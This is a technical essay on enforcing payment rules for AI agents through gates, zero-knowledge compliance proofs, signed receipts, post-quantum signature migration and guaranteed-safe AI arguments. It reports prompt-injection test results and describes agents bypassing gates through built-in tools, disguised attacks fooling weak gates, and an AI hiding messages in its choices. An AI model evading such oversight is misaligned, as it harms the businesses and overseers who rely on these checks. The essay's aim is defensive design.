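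The main example is an AI agent that books travel on a budget of 2,000 euros. It may make bookings of any size and in any order, as long as it proves each time that the total, including possible fees, stays within the budget. If a message tricks it into trying to send the customer's passport to a stranger, the call fails because the agent would have to prove a false statement. The Airlock doesn't need to detect the trick. But the customer still has to trust the Airlock's software and its descriptions of what each tool can do. If the description of the booking tool leaves out a fee, the agent can give a valid proof and still exceed the budget.

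### A working prototype

The prototype by Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, first circulated in July 2026 and published in September, produces a zero-knowledge proof before an agent acts. It is meant to establish three things:

- The prover knows the secret behind the agent's public identifier.
- The agent's plan has a particular SHA-256 hash.
- The plan and the agent's private attributes satisfy a policy built into the equations.

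A gateway checks the proof. It also checks that the request is recent and that nobody has used its one-time number before.

The proof covers 531 equations and is 805 bytes long. On a desktop computer, preparing the private data took 62 milliseconds, producing the proof took 352 and checking it took 309. These times include starting the software for each run, so the check itself is faster. The whole process takes under a second, compared with a minute and a half to prove a large model's output, because the policy involves much less computation.

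However, the prototype's proof has only 531 equations, too few to include a standard SHA-256 calculation, which alone takes tens of thousands in this type of proof. The prototype presumably computes the plan's hash outside the proof. If so, the gateway itself would have to hash the plan, and the proof would not show that the plan checked against the policy is the one with that hash.

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández list two larger gaps. One is *context binding*, which would tie the proof to the circumstances of the request. Without it, the agent could prove that a payment fits the budget when the month's total is 3,000 euros and later use that proof when the total is 18,000. The other is *execution binding*. A proof could show that a plan to pay supplier 17 satisfied the policy, but the software could then pay supplier 71. Ruling this out requires evidence from the moment of execution,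 such as an attestation or a receipt from the bank.

The proof also doesn't identify the policy version, and any change to the policy requires new equations. The proof system, Groth16, needs a one-off setup with secret random numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs. No outside expert has audited the equations.

### What the guarantee depends on

Sankar and colleagues guarantee that the agent cannot do anything the policy forbids, provided that the gate has accurate information, every action that matters passes through it, and the checker is correct. Their proofs cover the checker's decision but not the software that supplies the facts.

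Complete mediation can fail simply because the agent has another way to act. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, connected two agent programs to an external gate but left their built-in tools for commands, files and web access switched on. The model used the built-in tools for the sensitive action and bypassed the gate. Kodathala's strongest remedy is to give the passwords and keys only to the gate, which is also the remedy for a recorder. *Proof of Execution* (2026) proves that this kind of arrangement produces a complete record.

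*Proof of Execution* also separates cryptographic assumptions from assumptions about how a company has set up its system, and gives the setup assumptions their own error terms. This prevents the common mistake of overstating security by counting only cryptographic failures. If a proof system fails with probability $2^{-100}$ but there is a 1% chance that the agent still has a second bank login, the risk of an unchecked payment is about 1%.

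False inputs are a problem for both gates and certificates. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) calls this the "source-integrity gap" and assumes that the committed values are true. If the operator commits to a monthly total of 12,000 euros when the real total is 19,000, it can still prove that another 4,800 euros fit within the budget of 20,000. The bank could prevent this by signing the total itself.

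### Why good training cannot replace the gate

If a model reliably refused forbidden payments, the wholesaler might not need a gate. *Governable Individuals*, by Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), argues against relying on such refusals. The paper is mainly about robots that keep learning after delivery, but its argument also applies to an agent whose provider updates its model. Months of good behaviour don't show the wholesaler what the agent will be able to do after the next update.

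Training may also fail to teach the intended rule. When Qin and colleagues taught three small models a specific prohibition, the models mostly became more cautious in general. The rule worked little or no better than a scrambled version with no usable content. Two frontier models made sensible choices whether or not they were given the rule, so their good behaviour came from their earlier training, not the operator's instruction. The test had only 14 scenarios, and they may have been too easy to show whether a frontier model would follow an unusual rule.

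Models also differ widely in how often they refuse dangerous requests. Kodathala tested 15 models on eight attacks in which someone without authority asked for a dangerous action. Among the models that completed all eight, refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100%, and the most expensive model refused only half. The gate blocked every dangerous call the models made, because its decision did not depend on how convincing the request was.

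A gate still has to examine what an action does rather than what it is called. Qin and colleagues ran 32 disguised attacks against four kinds of gate. One that checked only the action's name let 75% through. Searching the command for suspicious text reduced this to 50%, checking file paths reduced it to 25%, and tracing what the action touched reduced it to zero. For the wholesaler, a rule about the tool "pay invoice" is of little use if the agent can send money to any account with a tool called "refund". Tracing is practical for a limited set of well-defined actions such as bank orders, but no method can trace every program an agent might write.

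### Blocked attacks and lost work

In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) report how more than 20 experts ranked the field's needs by importance. Permission frameworks for agents came third and formal verification of security properties ninth. Some of the authors disclose that they work for companies that sell related services.

Several groups have tested gates on simulated tasks in which an attacker tries to misdirect the agent. The table shows the results with and without each gate.

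| Gate and test | Successful attacks | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| LEANGUARD, direct attacks in seven fields | 57.9% → 5.9% | 53.1% → 12.5% |
| LEANGUARD, telecom only | 55.1% → 2.4% | about 75% in both cases |
| NOMOS, banking | 46.5% → 0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Progent, banking | 46.5% → 5.6% | 79.2% → 62.5% |
| aiAuthZ, banking | 0% → 0% | 100% → 80% |

LEANGUARD prevented a lot of useful work because Sankar and colleagues chose a policy that let the agent read data but not change anything. In telecom, where legitimate tasks rarely required changes, the gate prevented almost no useful work. They also tested it on customer-service tasks with a policy written for the job. The agents took at least 33 forbidden actions without the gate and none with it. When the gate also told them which rule they had broken, they completed 70.9% of tasks, compared with 72.7% without a gate,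 a difference that could be due to chance.

Gates for programming agents can also be fairly precise. Google DeepMind's *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) first runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and keeps the changes only if the policy allows them. On two benchmarks, it blocked every attack within its scope and wrongly stopped 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. The scope excludes attacks through systems Tether cannot trace, such as databases, and attacks that break no technical rule.

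Other gates let some attacks through because their policies are incomplete. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), 18 of 609 attacks succeeded despite the gate, four of them because the policy had no rule against a particular combination of actions.

A serious argument against rigid rules is that as models get better at resisting attacks, a gate will prevent fewer losses while continuing to block the same useful work. In aiAuthZ's banking test, no attack succeeded against either model, even without a gate. The gate blocked seven payments and other calls that would have helped the attacker, but it also refused a legitimate first payment to a new payee.

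The banking test by Yu and colleagues shows why a better-written rule may not solve this. A user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the payee's account number appears only in that file. NOMOS allows payments only to accounts the user has named or paid before, so it refuses the payment. Progent has a language model write a policy for each task. The user's request contains no account number, so Progent's policy cannot restrict the payee, and some payments to the attacker's account go through. The genuine account number and the attacker's both come from text the agent has read, and neither rule can distinguish them.

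Giving the decision to another language model is not an easy solution. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested gates in which a model judged each action. On office tasks with no attacker present, a strict judge reduced the share of completed tasks from 26.4% to 16.3%, while a more lenient judge did not change it.

Better information helps. A signed entry in the wholesaler's supplier register would distinguish the genuine account from the attacker's, though it would add some work for the employee who adds each new supplier. The gate can also help the agent correct a refused action. When LEANGUARD explained its refusals, agents later carried out 9.1% of the refused actions properly, up from 5.5%. A separate search program found a permitted alternative for 88 of 252 actions refused because of a wrong value, usually within a few milliseconds. Most of these changes sent a refund to the original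 payment method. Sankar and colleagues ran the search only on recorded refusals, so they do not know whether agents would have used the suggestions.

How much a fixed rule hinders an agent depends mostly on how often the agent has to do something new. The wholesaler pays the same three suppliers every month, so the gate would rarely get in its way. A travel agent that books a different hotel each time would need a new register entry for almost every payment, and a budget like the one in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* would suit it better.

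## How long the evidence stays valid

A dispute over a payment from March 2026 could reach a court in 2033, and many countries require businesses to keep payment records for six to ten years. The signature on the receipt will still verify in 2033, but it is good evidence only if nobody else had the private key in the meantime and nobody could forge a signature without it.

### Stolen keys and backdating

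On 3 June, a thief copies the key that signs the agent's orders and receipts. The operator notices on 20 June and revokes the key. From then on, the bank refuses any new order signed with it.

The thief can still forge old records. The time in a receipt is whatever the signer wrote there, so in July he can sign a receipt for a payment on 12 March, and it will have a valid signature and a date before the theft. If the auditor accepts every receipt dated before 3 June, she accepts his forgeries too, but if she rejects everything the key ever signed, the wholesaler loses months of genuine evidence. A dishonest operator could also report a theft that never happened in order to disown a genuine receipt for 5,800 euros, and it can backdate receipts because it has the key.

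A *trusted timestamp* replaces the signer's clock with someone else's. The recorder sends the hash of receipt $e$ to a timestamping authority, which adds the time $t$ and signs both with its own key $sk_T$:

$$\tau = \mathrm{Sign}(sk_T, (H(e), t)) .$$

The authority never sees the receipt, but its signature shows that the receipt existed by time $t$. If $t$ is before 3 June, the thief cannot have made it. The timestamp doesn't show how long before $t$ the receipt was made. To show that it was made after a certain time, the signer can include in it a value nobody could have known earlier, such as the hash of the latest block on a public blockchain.

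Anchoring the root of the operator's log does the same for many receipts at once. If the operator publishes a root every hour, a thief who gets the key at 14:20 can rewrite only what the recorder has logged since 14:00. At 212 payments a month, that is usually one payment or none.

Neither method helps with the period between the theft and its discovery. From 3 to 20 June, the thief can sign false receipts and get genuine timestamps for them. The auditor should treat receipts from those days as unproven unless the bank's records confirm them. Often nobody knows the exact day of the theft, so she has to start from the last day the key was certainly safe.

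A *hardware security module* signs data but never releases the key, so an intruder on the operator's server can make it sign false receipts only while he has access. Replacing the key every month and destroying the old one also limits forgery, because a thief who breaks in during June won't find the key for March. An outsider can't easily tell whether the operator destroyed the old key, so the operator still needs to anchor its log. The auditor also has to keep the old public keys, certificates and revocation lists to be able to check the March receipts.

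### The disclosures of December 2026

Keeping a private key secret doesn't help if others can calculate it. In Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme based on an elliptic curve, the private key amounts to a large whole number $k$. The public key is the point $K = kG$, where $G$ is a fixed point on the curve. Computing $K$ from $k$ takes a fraction of a millisecond, but the best published method for recovering $k$ from $K$ needs about $2^{126}$ steps, far more than any computer can perform. If somebody found a quick method, anyone with the public key could forge signatures, just like a thief who had stolen the private key.

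On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) advised the owners and suppliers of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to *post-quantum cryptography*, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The agency explained that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. In a joint statement with two other US agencies that day, the NSA judged that these advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", but called on industry and government to upgrade "expeditiously". The next day, NIST (2026) said it "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards and urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" the transition.

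On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had independently discovered flaws in some of the cryptography used across the internet while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so they were there from the start. The companies said that the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. They named no algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Both plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

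In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) uses the list of algorithms that the NSA told organisations to search for in their systems to try to work out which ones are affected. The list includes Ed25519's family and most other elliptic curves, but not RSA, an older method based on multiplying large primes. He infers that 256-bit elliptic curves, including the one in Ed25519, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought.

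Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure. The NSA's earlier guidance already favoured RSA with long keys and the larger curve P-384, so he would expect the same list even if there were no new attack. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, adds that the NSA typically recommends one algorithm from each broad family, so leaving one out doesn't imply it is insecure.

Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed on the discovery. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that he advised assuming anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk. This goes further than Valsorda, who thinks RSA might still do as a stopgap. Prince probably knows more, but he gave no details, and someone in his position might recommend replacing both even if only one were affected. Hurst's objection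 to reading too much into the list is a good one, and the public wording doesn't settle the matter. Hurst and Valsorda still agree that organisations should move to the new standards now.

### What would fail with elliptic curves

Most draft formats for agent receipts use Ed25519. If it failed, a forger could sign receipts in the name of the agent, the operator or the bank, so even a receipt from the bank would no longer be good evidence against the operator. Other kinds of evidence would hold up better:

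| Evidence | What it relies on | If elliptic curves failed |
|---|---|---|
| Receipts and delegated credentials | Mostly elliptic-curve signatures | Anyone could sign in another party's name |
| Merkle roots already published | Hashes | The roots would still fix the content of the log |
| Basu's receipts for tool calls | A hash with a secret key | No change |
| Compliance certificates made with Groth16 | Elliptic curves | Anyone could "prove" that a forbidden payment obeyed the rule |
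| Solberg's proofs of a model's output | Hashes | No change |
| Hardware attestations | Mostly elliptic-curve signatures | Anyone could forge a report that the approved gate had run |

The new discoveries probably don't affect the hashes. The companies said that NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected, and one of those standards, SLH-DSA, builds its signatures entirely from hash functions such as SHA-256. A serious weakness in those functions would probably have affected SLH-DSA too.

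Anyone who could recover $k$ from $kG$ could forge Groth16 proofs, because the public parameters contain the secret numbers from the setup in that form. They could do this even if everyone at the setup had destroyed those numbers. The private data behind old proofs would stay hidden, because the proofs don't contain enough information to reveal it.

Encrypted records are more exposed. If the bank's encrypted receipts in Figuera's protocol rely on an elliptic curve, anyone who copies the transparency log today could read them once someone breaks the curve. Re-encrypting the receipts later would not protect those copies.

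Hardware can be the slowest part to change. The NSA warns that the algorithms in firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust may be difficult to update during a device's lifetime. An operator might have to buy new processors if its current ones can sign attestations only with an elliptic curve.

### The cost of larger signatures

The main replacement for Ed25519 is ML-DSA, a NIST standard based on *lattices*, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. An Ed25519 signature takes 64 bytes, and one from ML-DSA-44, the smallest version, takes 2,420. A million signatures take 64 MB with Ed25519 and about 2.4 GB with ML-DSA-44, and storing the extra data costs a few cents a month. ML-DSA-44 signatures for the wholesaler's 212 payments in March would take about half a megabyte.

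The size matters more when an agent has to send signatures with each request. To pay through a sub-agent, the bank needs two credentials and an order, which together contain three signatures and two public keys. With Ed25519, these take $3 \cdot 64 + 2 \cdot 32 = 256$ bytes. With ML-DSA-44, whose public keys have 1,312 bytes, they take

$$3 \cdot 2{,}420 + 2 \cdot 1{,}312 = 9{,}884 \text{ bytes}.$$

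Clients usually send access tokens in the header of a web request, and many web servers reject headers larger than about 8 kilobytes. Developers would have to raise that limit or send the credentials another way.

For logs, the recorder can sign in batches. If it puts 1,000 receipts in a Merkle tree and signs only the root, a million receipts need 1,000 ML-DSA signatures, or 2.4 MB. An auditor checking one receipt also needs an inclusion proof of ten hashes, which is 320 bytes. However, a receipt has no post-quantum signature until its batch is full.

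The recorder can also sign with both schemes during the transition. A forger then has to break both schemes if the verifier requires both signatures, but only the weaker one if the verifier accepts either.

Old keys cause a similar problem. Hurst points out that an attacker who can forge certificates under an old root key threatens every program that still trusts that key, even if the program already trusts the replacement. The bank therefore isn't protected until it stops accepting orders under the wholesaler's old key.

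ML-DSA may eventually become insecure too. Anthropic published separate research on lattices in the same week as the NSA's warning. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the result does not break ML-DSA in practice, but has left the company "somewhat less confident" in ML-DSA's mathematics over the long run. SLH-DSA avoids lattices, but its smallest signatures take 7,856 bytes, which is a lot to add to every receipt but very little if only one root is signed each hour. Someone designing a receipt format now should expect to change the algorithm more than once.

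### Renewing old evidence

New signatures protect new receipts, but preserving an old one requires showing that it already existed when its signature was still hard to forge. *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)*, a 2007 IETF standard, does this with a new timestamp that covers the data and all its earlier timestamps. For receipt 41, it could work as follows.

1. In March 2026, the agent's recorder signs the receipt with Ed25519, and the operator publishes the root of the log.
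2. In January 2027, a timestamping authority signs the root and the date with ML-DSA.
3. In 2029, somebody publishes a practical way to forge Ed25519 signatures.
4. In 2033, the auditor shows the court the receipt, its inclusion proof and the ML-DSA timestamp. The receipt existed in January 2027, so nobody could have forged it with a method found in 2029.

If the authority had signed only in 2030, the timestamp would prove that the receipt existed in 2030. By then, anyone could have written a receipt dated March 2026 and signed it with a forged Ed25519 signature. The genuine receipt and the forgery would both verify, and both could get a genuine timestamp, so no later calculation on the two files could distinguish them. If the operator had published the old root in March 2026 and others had kept dated copies, those copies would still help, but the auditor would be relying on them instead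 of the signature.

In general, suppose the receipt has timestamps from times $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_k$. Let $b_0$ be the moment when someone could first forge the original signature, and $b_i$ the moment when someone could first forge timestamp $i$, whether by breaking the scheme or stealing the authority's key. The chain of evidence holds if

$$t_{i+1} < b_i \quad\text{for } i = 0, 1, \dots, k-1,$$

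and nobody can yet forge the last timestamp.

The moment $b_i$, when a forger first had the ability, may come years before anyone announces the weakness. Anthropic and OpenAI note that theirs are not the only research labs, and others may have found the same weaknesses without reporting them. Since the two companies are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, a court may later be unable to establish when forgery first became possible. It is therefore safest to renew evidence as soon as there is serious doubt about a scheme.

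Government deadlines are too late for this purpose. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), a US executive order gives federal agencies until 2031 to replace digital signatures in their most important systems. A wholesaler that waited until then to renew its records would rely on Ed25519 for another four years.

Renewal takes very little work, because the IETF standard requires a timestamp only for the root of a hash tree. One ML-DSA signature of 2,420 bytes can cover a million receipts together with their old signatures. Anyone with a copy of the root can request the timestamp, so the auditor doesn't need the operator's help. She should also include the public keys and revocation lists she would need in court. Bouncy Castle, which is free software, can already renew timestamps in this format, according to the security company Keyfactor.

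The operator could instead re-sign all its old receipts with ML-DSA. That takes 2.4 GB per million receipts, and the auditor would have to check each one against the old root, because the operator could change entries while re-signing. The operator also can't re-sign on behalf of the bank.

If the hash function is weakening, a new timestamp on the old root is not enough, because a forger might find a different receipt with the same hash. *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)* (Brandner and Hunter, 2004), an early draft of the standard, therefore distinguishes simple timestamp renewal from the more complex renewal of the hash tree. Renewing the tree requires hashing all the original receipts again with a stronger function, so the archive must still have them.

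A provider can timestamp an old proof of computation like any other record, but it can also make a new one after the old proof system has failed. This is possible because whether a given model produces an order for 4,800 euros from a given prompt and seed is a mathematical fact that doesn't depend on the date. The provider must have anchored its commitments to the weights, prompt, seed and answer in time, or it could pick a prompt afterwards that gives the answer it wants. It must also have kept the data itself. If it deleted the model in 2028, nobody can produce a new proof for the court in 2033.

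## Whether an action that passes every check is harmless

Suppose the payment of 4,800 euros passes every check. The right key signed the order, the wholesaler had authorised it, the log is complete, the bank moved the money, the declared program and model ran, and the order obeyed the payment rule. The payment may still have been a mistake. Some AI safety researchers argue that good enough rules would prevent this, because any action that passed the checks would be safe.

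### The case for safety by proof

Their argument has four premises:

1. Every harmful action breaks at least one written rule.
2. A machine can tell, before an action takes effect, whether it breaks one of these rules.
3. Every action goes through this check.
4. No action that breaks a rule passes the check.

If all four are true, no harmful action takes effect. The last two are complete mediation and soundness. Complete mediation can fail if, for instance, the agent has a second bank login, and soundness can fail if the gate relies on a false delivery note, but engineers know roughly what it takes to secure both. The first two are more controversial.

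Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the boldest version of the argument in *Provably safe systems*. They want secure hardware in drones, DNA synthesisers and data centres that permits an action only after checking a proof that the action obeys a formal rule. Even an untrustworthy AI could supply the proof, because no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false statement. Tegmark and Omohundro call this the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They argue that if a computer system has no proof of safety, there must be some way to make it unsafe, and a capable enough AI may find it. They want people to set the rules and AI to help make them complete.

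*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes an approach with three parts. A *world model* mathematically predicts the effects of an action, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may only put an upper limit on the probability of harm, as Martinez Suñe points out in reply to a critic who accused the approach of promising a failure rate of zero.

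Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Governable AI*, place a rule-checking module between an AI and the machinery it controls. They assume that the AI is hostile and has unlimited intelligence but cannot tamper with the hardware, and they prove that every command reaching the machinery is acceptable. However, the proof starts from the assumption that people can write adequate rules:

$$\exists q \;\; \forall c, s: \quad \mathrm{rectify}(c, q, s) \in \mathrm{Acceptable}(s)$$

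Here $\mathrm{rectify}(c, q, s)$ is the module's output for command $c$ under the rules $q$ when the machinery is in state $s$. The formula already includes the claim that the right rules make every command acceptable. The rest of the proof shows that the AI cannot replace the module or the rules, which is useful but doesn't support the first premise. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't address whether the rules are complete.

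In tests of the module, GPT-4o-mini had to find its way across small maps. Without the module, it succeeded 90% of the time on 3×3 maps, 70% on 5×5 and 10% on 7×7. When the module rejected illegal moves and requested new ones, the model always succeeded. Leaving the road is the only thing that can go wrong on such a map, so one rule covers every harm, but it is harder to write rules that cover every harm in a business.

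### Harm that breaks no rule

Suppose the wholesaler also lets the agent order stock. In March, a customer makes one unusually large purchase of label rolls, and the agent mistakes it for a trend. It places ten 4,800-euro orders with supplier 17, each for 40 cartons. The cartons arrive, the warehouse clerk counts them correctly, and the agent pays the ten invoices. The wholesaler normally sells five cartons a month, so it has spent 48,000 euros on more than six years' supply.

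Every payment was below 5,000 euros and went to an approved supplier. An auditor would find no forged signature, missing entry or broken rule.

The rule the wholesaler wants is "order only what we need", but a machine can't apply it. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, calling harm "a vague predicate" because people disagree about borderline cases. One of their examples is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Checking this rule would take a very detailed world model, because whether advice does harm can depend on many different facts about the world. A rule against advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful avoids the need for such detail, but the verifier would need a reliable way to find out what the chatbot believes.

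The usual solution is a rule about something measurable that tends to accompany the harm. The wholesaler could forbid orders for any product when the stock already covers three months of sales. Three months of sales for the label rolls is 15 cartons, so the agent could make the first order but not the other nine. The rule would also block a sensible bulk purchase before a price rise, and it doesn't work for new products, which have no sales history. Exempting new products would let the agent order ten that nobody wants, but without an exemption it could never try one.

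A trained model could instead judge whether an order looks sensible. The specifications that Dalrymple and colleagues describe include some that use neural networks to recognise concepts nobody can define exactly. The check then makes the same mistakes as the network, and the safety filter that Jin and colleagues attested missed 46% of unsafe content.

Failing to act can also do harm, and a gate that only blocks actions can't prevent that. A rule that forbade every action would block all the harmful ones, but it would also block payments to suppliers, who would soon stop delivering.

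Some disagreements about harm are about whose interests count. Suppose the wholesaler's agent pays every invoice on the last permitted day. The wholesaler keeps its money longer, but a small supplier may struggle to pay its staff. Calculation can't settle whether this is harm. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* lists as an open problem how to give the people affected by a specification a say in the risks it allows.

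*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, argues that a specification only has to say which situations the system must stay out of, not capture everything people want. This is a reasonable aim, and the wholesaler's payment rule is a small example of it. But it weakens the conclusion from "no harm occurs" to "none of the listed harms occurs", and nobody had listed a six-year supply of label rolls as a harm.

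The same proposed defence also gives the AI fewer choices. The payment rule allows 1.5 million orders, so choosing one conveys $\log_2 1{,}500{,}000 \approx 20.5$ bits of information. An AI could use that freedom to do damage or pass on a hidden message. If the verifier also requires a proof that only one answer is correct, the AI can only give that answer or decline, which conveys one bit. For the wholesaler, a purchase order signed by an employee could fix the payee and the amount, so the agent could only pay or not pay. This would have prevented the ten orders if the employee had noticed that nobody needed the labels.

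### Many actions, or many agents

Each order for 40 cartons is a small mistake, and most of the damage comes from making it ten times. A rule that checks each payment separately can't detect the repetition, but a rule can also check the running total. With a monthly budget of 20,000 euros, the gate would allow four payments of 4,800 euros (19,200 in total) and refuse the fifth.

Counting is harder when several agents spend from the same budget. Suppose the total is 15,000 euros and two agents each submit an order for 4,800. If the gate checks both before it updates the total, each order appears to bring it to 19,800, and both pass. The real total is then 24,600. The gate therefore has to reserve the money for one order before it checks the next. The module designed by Wang and colleagues can't do this alone, because they restrict its decisions to functions that store nothing, so another trusted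 component would have to keep the total.

Somebody also has to know in advance what to count. A budget in euros limits spending on the label rolls but doesn't show that they are filling the warehouse. Harmful combinations can also involve different kinds of action. One agent might tell a courier when a customer's delivery is due, while another asks a printer for a quote that mentions the customer's new product. Neither message reveals much, but a competitor who obtained both could work out the launch date.

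If the agents belong to different companies, perhaps nobody can see the total. Suppose fifty wholesalers' agents read the same report of a coming label shortage, and each orders three months of extra stock. The supplier sells out, the price doubles, and small shops that need labels that week can't get any. Every agent stayed within its budget, and no wholesaler's gate had information about the other forty-nine orders.

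Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that networks of provable contracts could make each participant take account of the costs it imposes on others, and that this might "completely eliminate social dilemmas". For example, each wholesaler might have to pay a surcharge when total orders exceed supply. But the companies would first have to agree on how large that cost is and who measures it, and those that stayed out could still buy early without paying the surcharge. A simpler remedy in this case is for the supplier, which receives all fifty orders, to limit how much each customer may buy. But a gate cannot enforce a limit on the total when no single party sees all the actions.

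### The theorem on gatekeeping

Agents also write programs, which are harder to check than payment orders. Suppose the agent writes a script to tidy the supplier register, and a gatekeeper must decide from the code whether to let it run. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) proved that no gatekeeper can certify every safe program without also certifying at least one unsafe one, even with a perfectly clear rule and unlimited time.

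In this example, a program must never open a safe. The gatekeeper may approve a program based only on a certificate, which here means any finite piece of evidence that a machine can check.

The proof relies on the *halting problem*, the question of whether a given program ever stops. Alan Turing's work showed that no program can answer this correctly for every program. If one could, somebody could write a second program that runs the first on its own code and then does the opposite of the answer. The second program would run forever if the answer was "stops" and stop if the answer was "runs forever", so the answer would be wrong either way.

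The argument about the safe then goes as follows.

1. Take any puzzle whose solution a computer can search for, and write the program "solve this puzzle, then open the safe".
2. If the puzzle has a solution, the program eventually finds it and opens the safe. If it has none, the program searches forever and the safe stays shut. The program is therefore safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution.
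3. Suppose that every safe program had a certificate and no unsafe program did. For any puzzle, a computer could then search for a solution and a certificate at the same time, and one of the two searches would succeed.
4. The computer would thus find out, for every puzzle, whether the search for a solution ever ends. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The puzzle can be ordinary. A program might check the even numbers from 4 upwards and open the safe if it found one that was not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, and there is none below $4 \times 10^{18}$. But the conjecture was still unproved when Pérez-Acle wrote, so nobody could certify that the program would never open the safe.

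According to the paper's abstract, "no safe program can be cleared for good", but the theorem shows only that no set of rules covers *all* safe programs. A script that contains no instruction to open the safe, for example, is easy to certify.

Pérez-Acle also considers two other rules. One requires a program to publish the same report no matter which of two secrets it was given, and the other requires it to answer every customer eventually. The table shows whether a gatekeeper is guaranteed to eventually confirm every violation, or every case of compliance.

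| Rule | Every violation? | Every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes, by running the program | No |
| Publish the same report for both secrets | No | No |
| Eventually answer every customer | No | No |
| Any of these, within a fixed number of steps | Yes | Yes, but some programs take about as long to check as to run |

A gatekeeper can confirm some leaks, for instance if one version of the report says 4,800 where the other says 5,800. But if one version is only shorter so far, the gatekeeper can't confirm a leak, because the rest may or may not still arrive. It also can't confirm that a waiting customer will never get an answer, because one might come tomorrow.

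Longer rulebooks don't solve the problem. For any rulebook that never certifies an unsafe program, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program, about as long as the rulebook, that the rulebook fails to certify. The program does something unsafe if the rulebook certifies it, and otherwise does nothing. Certifying the program would therefore make it unsafe, so the rulebook doesn't certify it, and the program does nothing and is safe.

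With a time limit, the gatekeeper can decide every case by running the program in an isolated copy of the system until the limit. But no check that is always right can be much faster for every program. A program can run the check on itself and then do the opposite of what the check predicts, so any verdict on that program that arrives well before the limit is wrong. If scripts may run for an hour, a check that never errs may take about an hour too.

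Failing to find a proof that a system is safe doesn't show that the system is flawed, which weakens Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that a system without a proof of safety must have a flaw. A real computer has finitely many states, so if it is safe, a proof exists, even if that proof has to check every state. But a program with 100 bits of memory has $2^{100}$ states, more than $10^{30}$, so the proof may be too long for anyone to find or check.

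### How often the problem arises

Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of different lengths and ran each for a limited number of steps to see whether it broke a rule. Of these programs, 1.6% were unsafe, and most of the unsafe ones broke a rule almost immediately. Among the longest programs, an 8-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, a 16-step test missed 2.9%, and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length.

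For the rule about secrets, however, the test wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on program length, no matter how long it ran. These programs published the same endless report for both secrets but at different speeds, so the report for one secret was always ahead of the report for the other.

The simulations suggest that programs that defeat a short test are rare unless someone writes them to do so. That rarity offers little protection if an attacker can influence what the agent writes. Random instructions are also a poor model of an agent's scripts, and Pérez-Acle doesn't claim that the rates apply to real agents.

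### Why a gate can work anyway

A gatekeeper doesn't have to judge every program correctly. If $O$ is the set of programs it must let through, $P$ the set of all safe programs and $A$ the set it admits, it only needs

$$O \subseteq A \subseteq P .$$

The verifier may therefore refuse any program it can't certify, as long as the wholesaler can do without that program. The verifier for eBPF, a system for extending the core of an operating system, already admits only extensions it can prove safe. Programmers can adapt by writing code that is easy to check.

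The gatekeeper also refuses some safe programs. Pérez-Acle measured this on small abstract machines, using a gatekeeper that admitted only those with no forbidden operation anywhere. It admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. The paper's certificates did better, settling 98.2% of cases for the rule about the safe on programs of up to four instructions.

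The gate on the wholesaler's payments avoids the problem because it examines a finished order and doesn't have to predict what a program will do. Comparing the order's amount and payee with the rule takes a fixed number of steps. If a script tries to pay supplier 71, the gate can let the script run and stop the payment. The theorem matters more to a company that wants to approve an agent's software in advance and then let it run unsupervised.

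Pérez-Acle notes that the forbidden operation is "a specified event, not a model of harm". The theorem assumes that somebody has already written the right rule. In the label-roll case, the gate could instantly and correctly determine that each order was within the rule, so the lack of a suitable rule was the more serious problem.

### Proofs about the physical world

A verifier needs a world model to forbid harmful effects instead of named operations. Critics mainly object that nobody can prove such a model accurate. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes one critic, Andrew Dickson, on the Perseverance Mars lander. Its engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software contained no programming errors, but they had none about the landing, and a defective transistor could still have made the software fail. Dickson adds that a world model needs detailed data about starting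 conditions, which is often unavailable. He also doubts that a machine's owner can tell whether it is the one the proof describes. Attestation partly answers this objection by identifying the software, but it doesn't detect every hardware change.

Another critic, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the necessary biology is far beyond current science and would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

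Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose a proof covers $n$ steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step. The system then meets its specification in the real world with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n .$$

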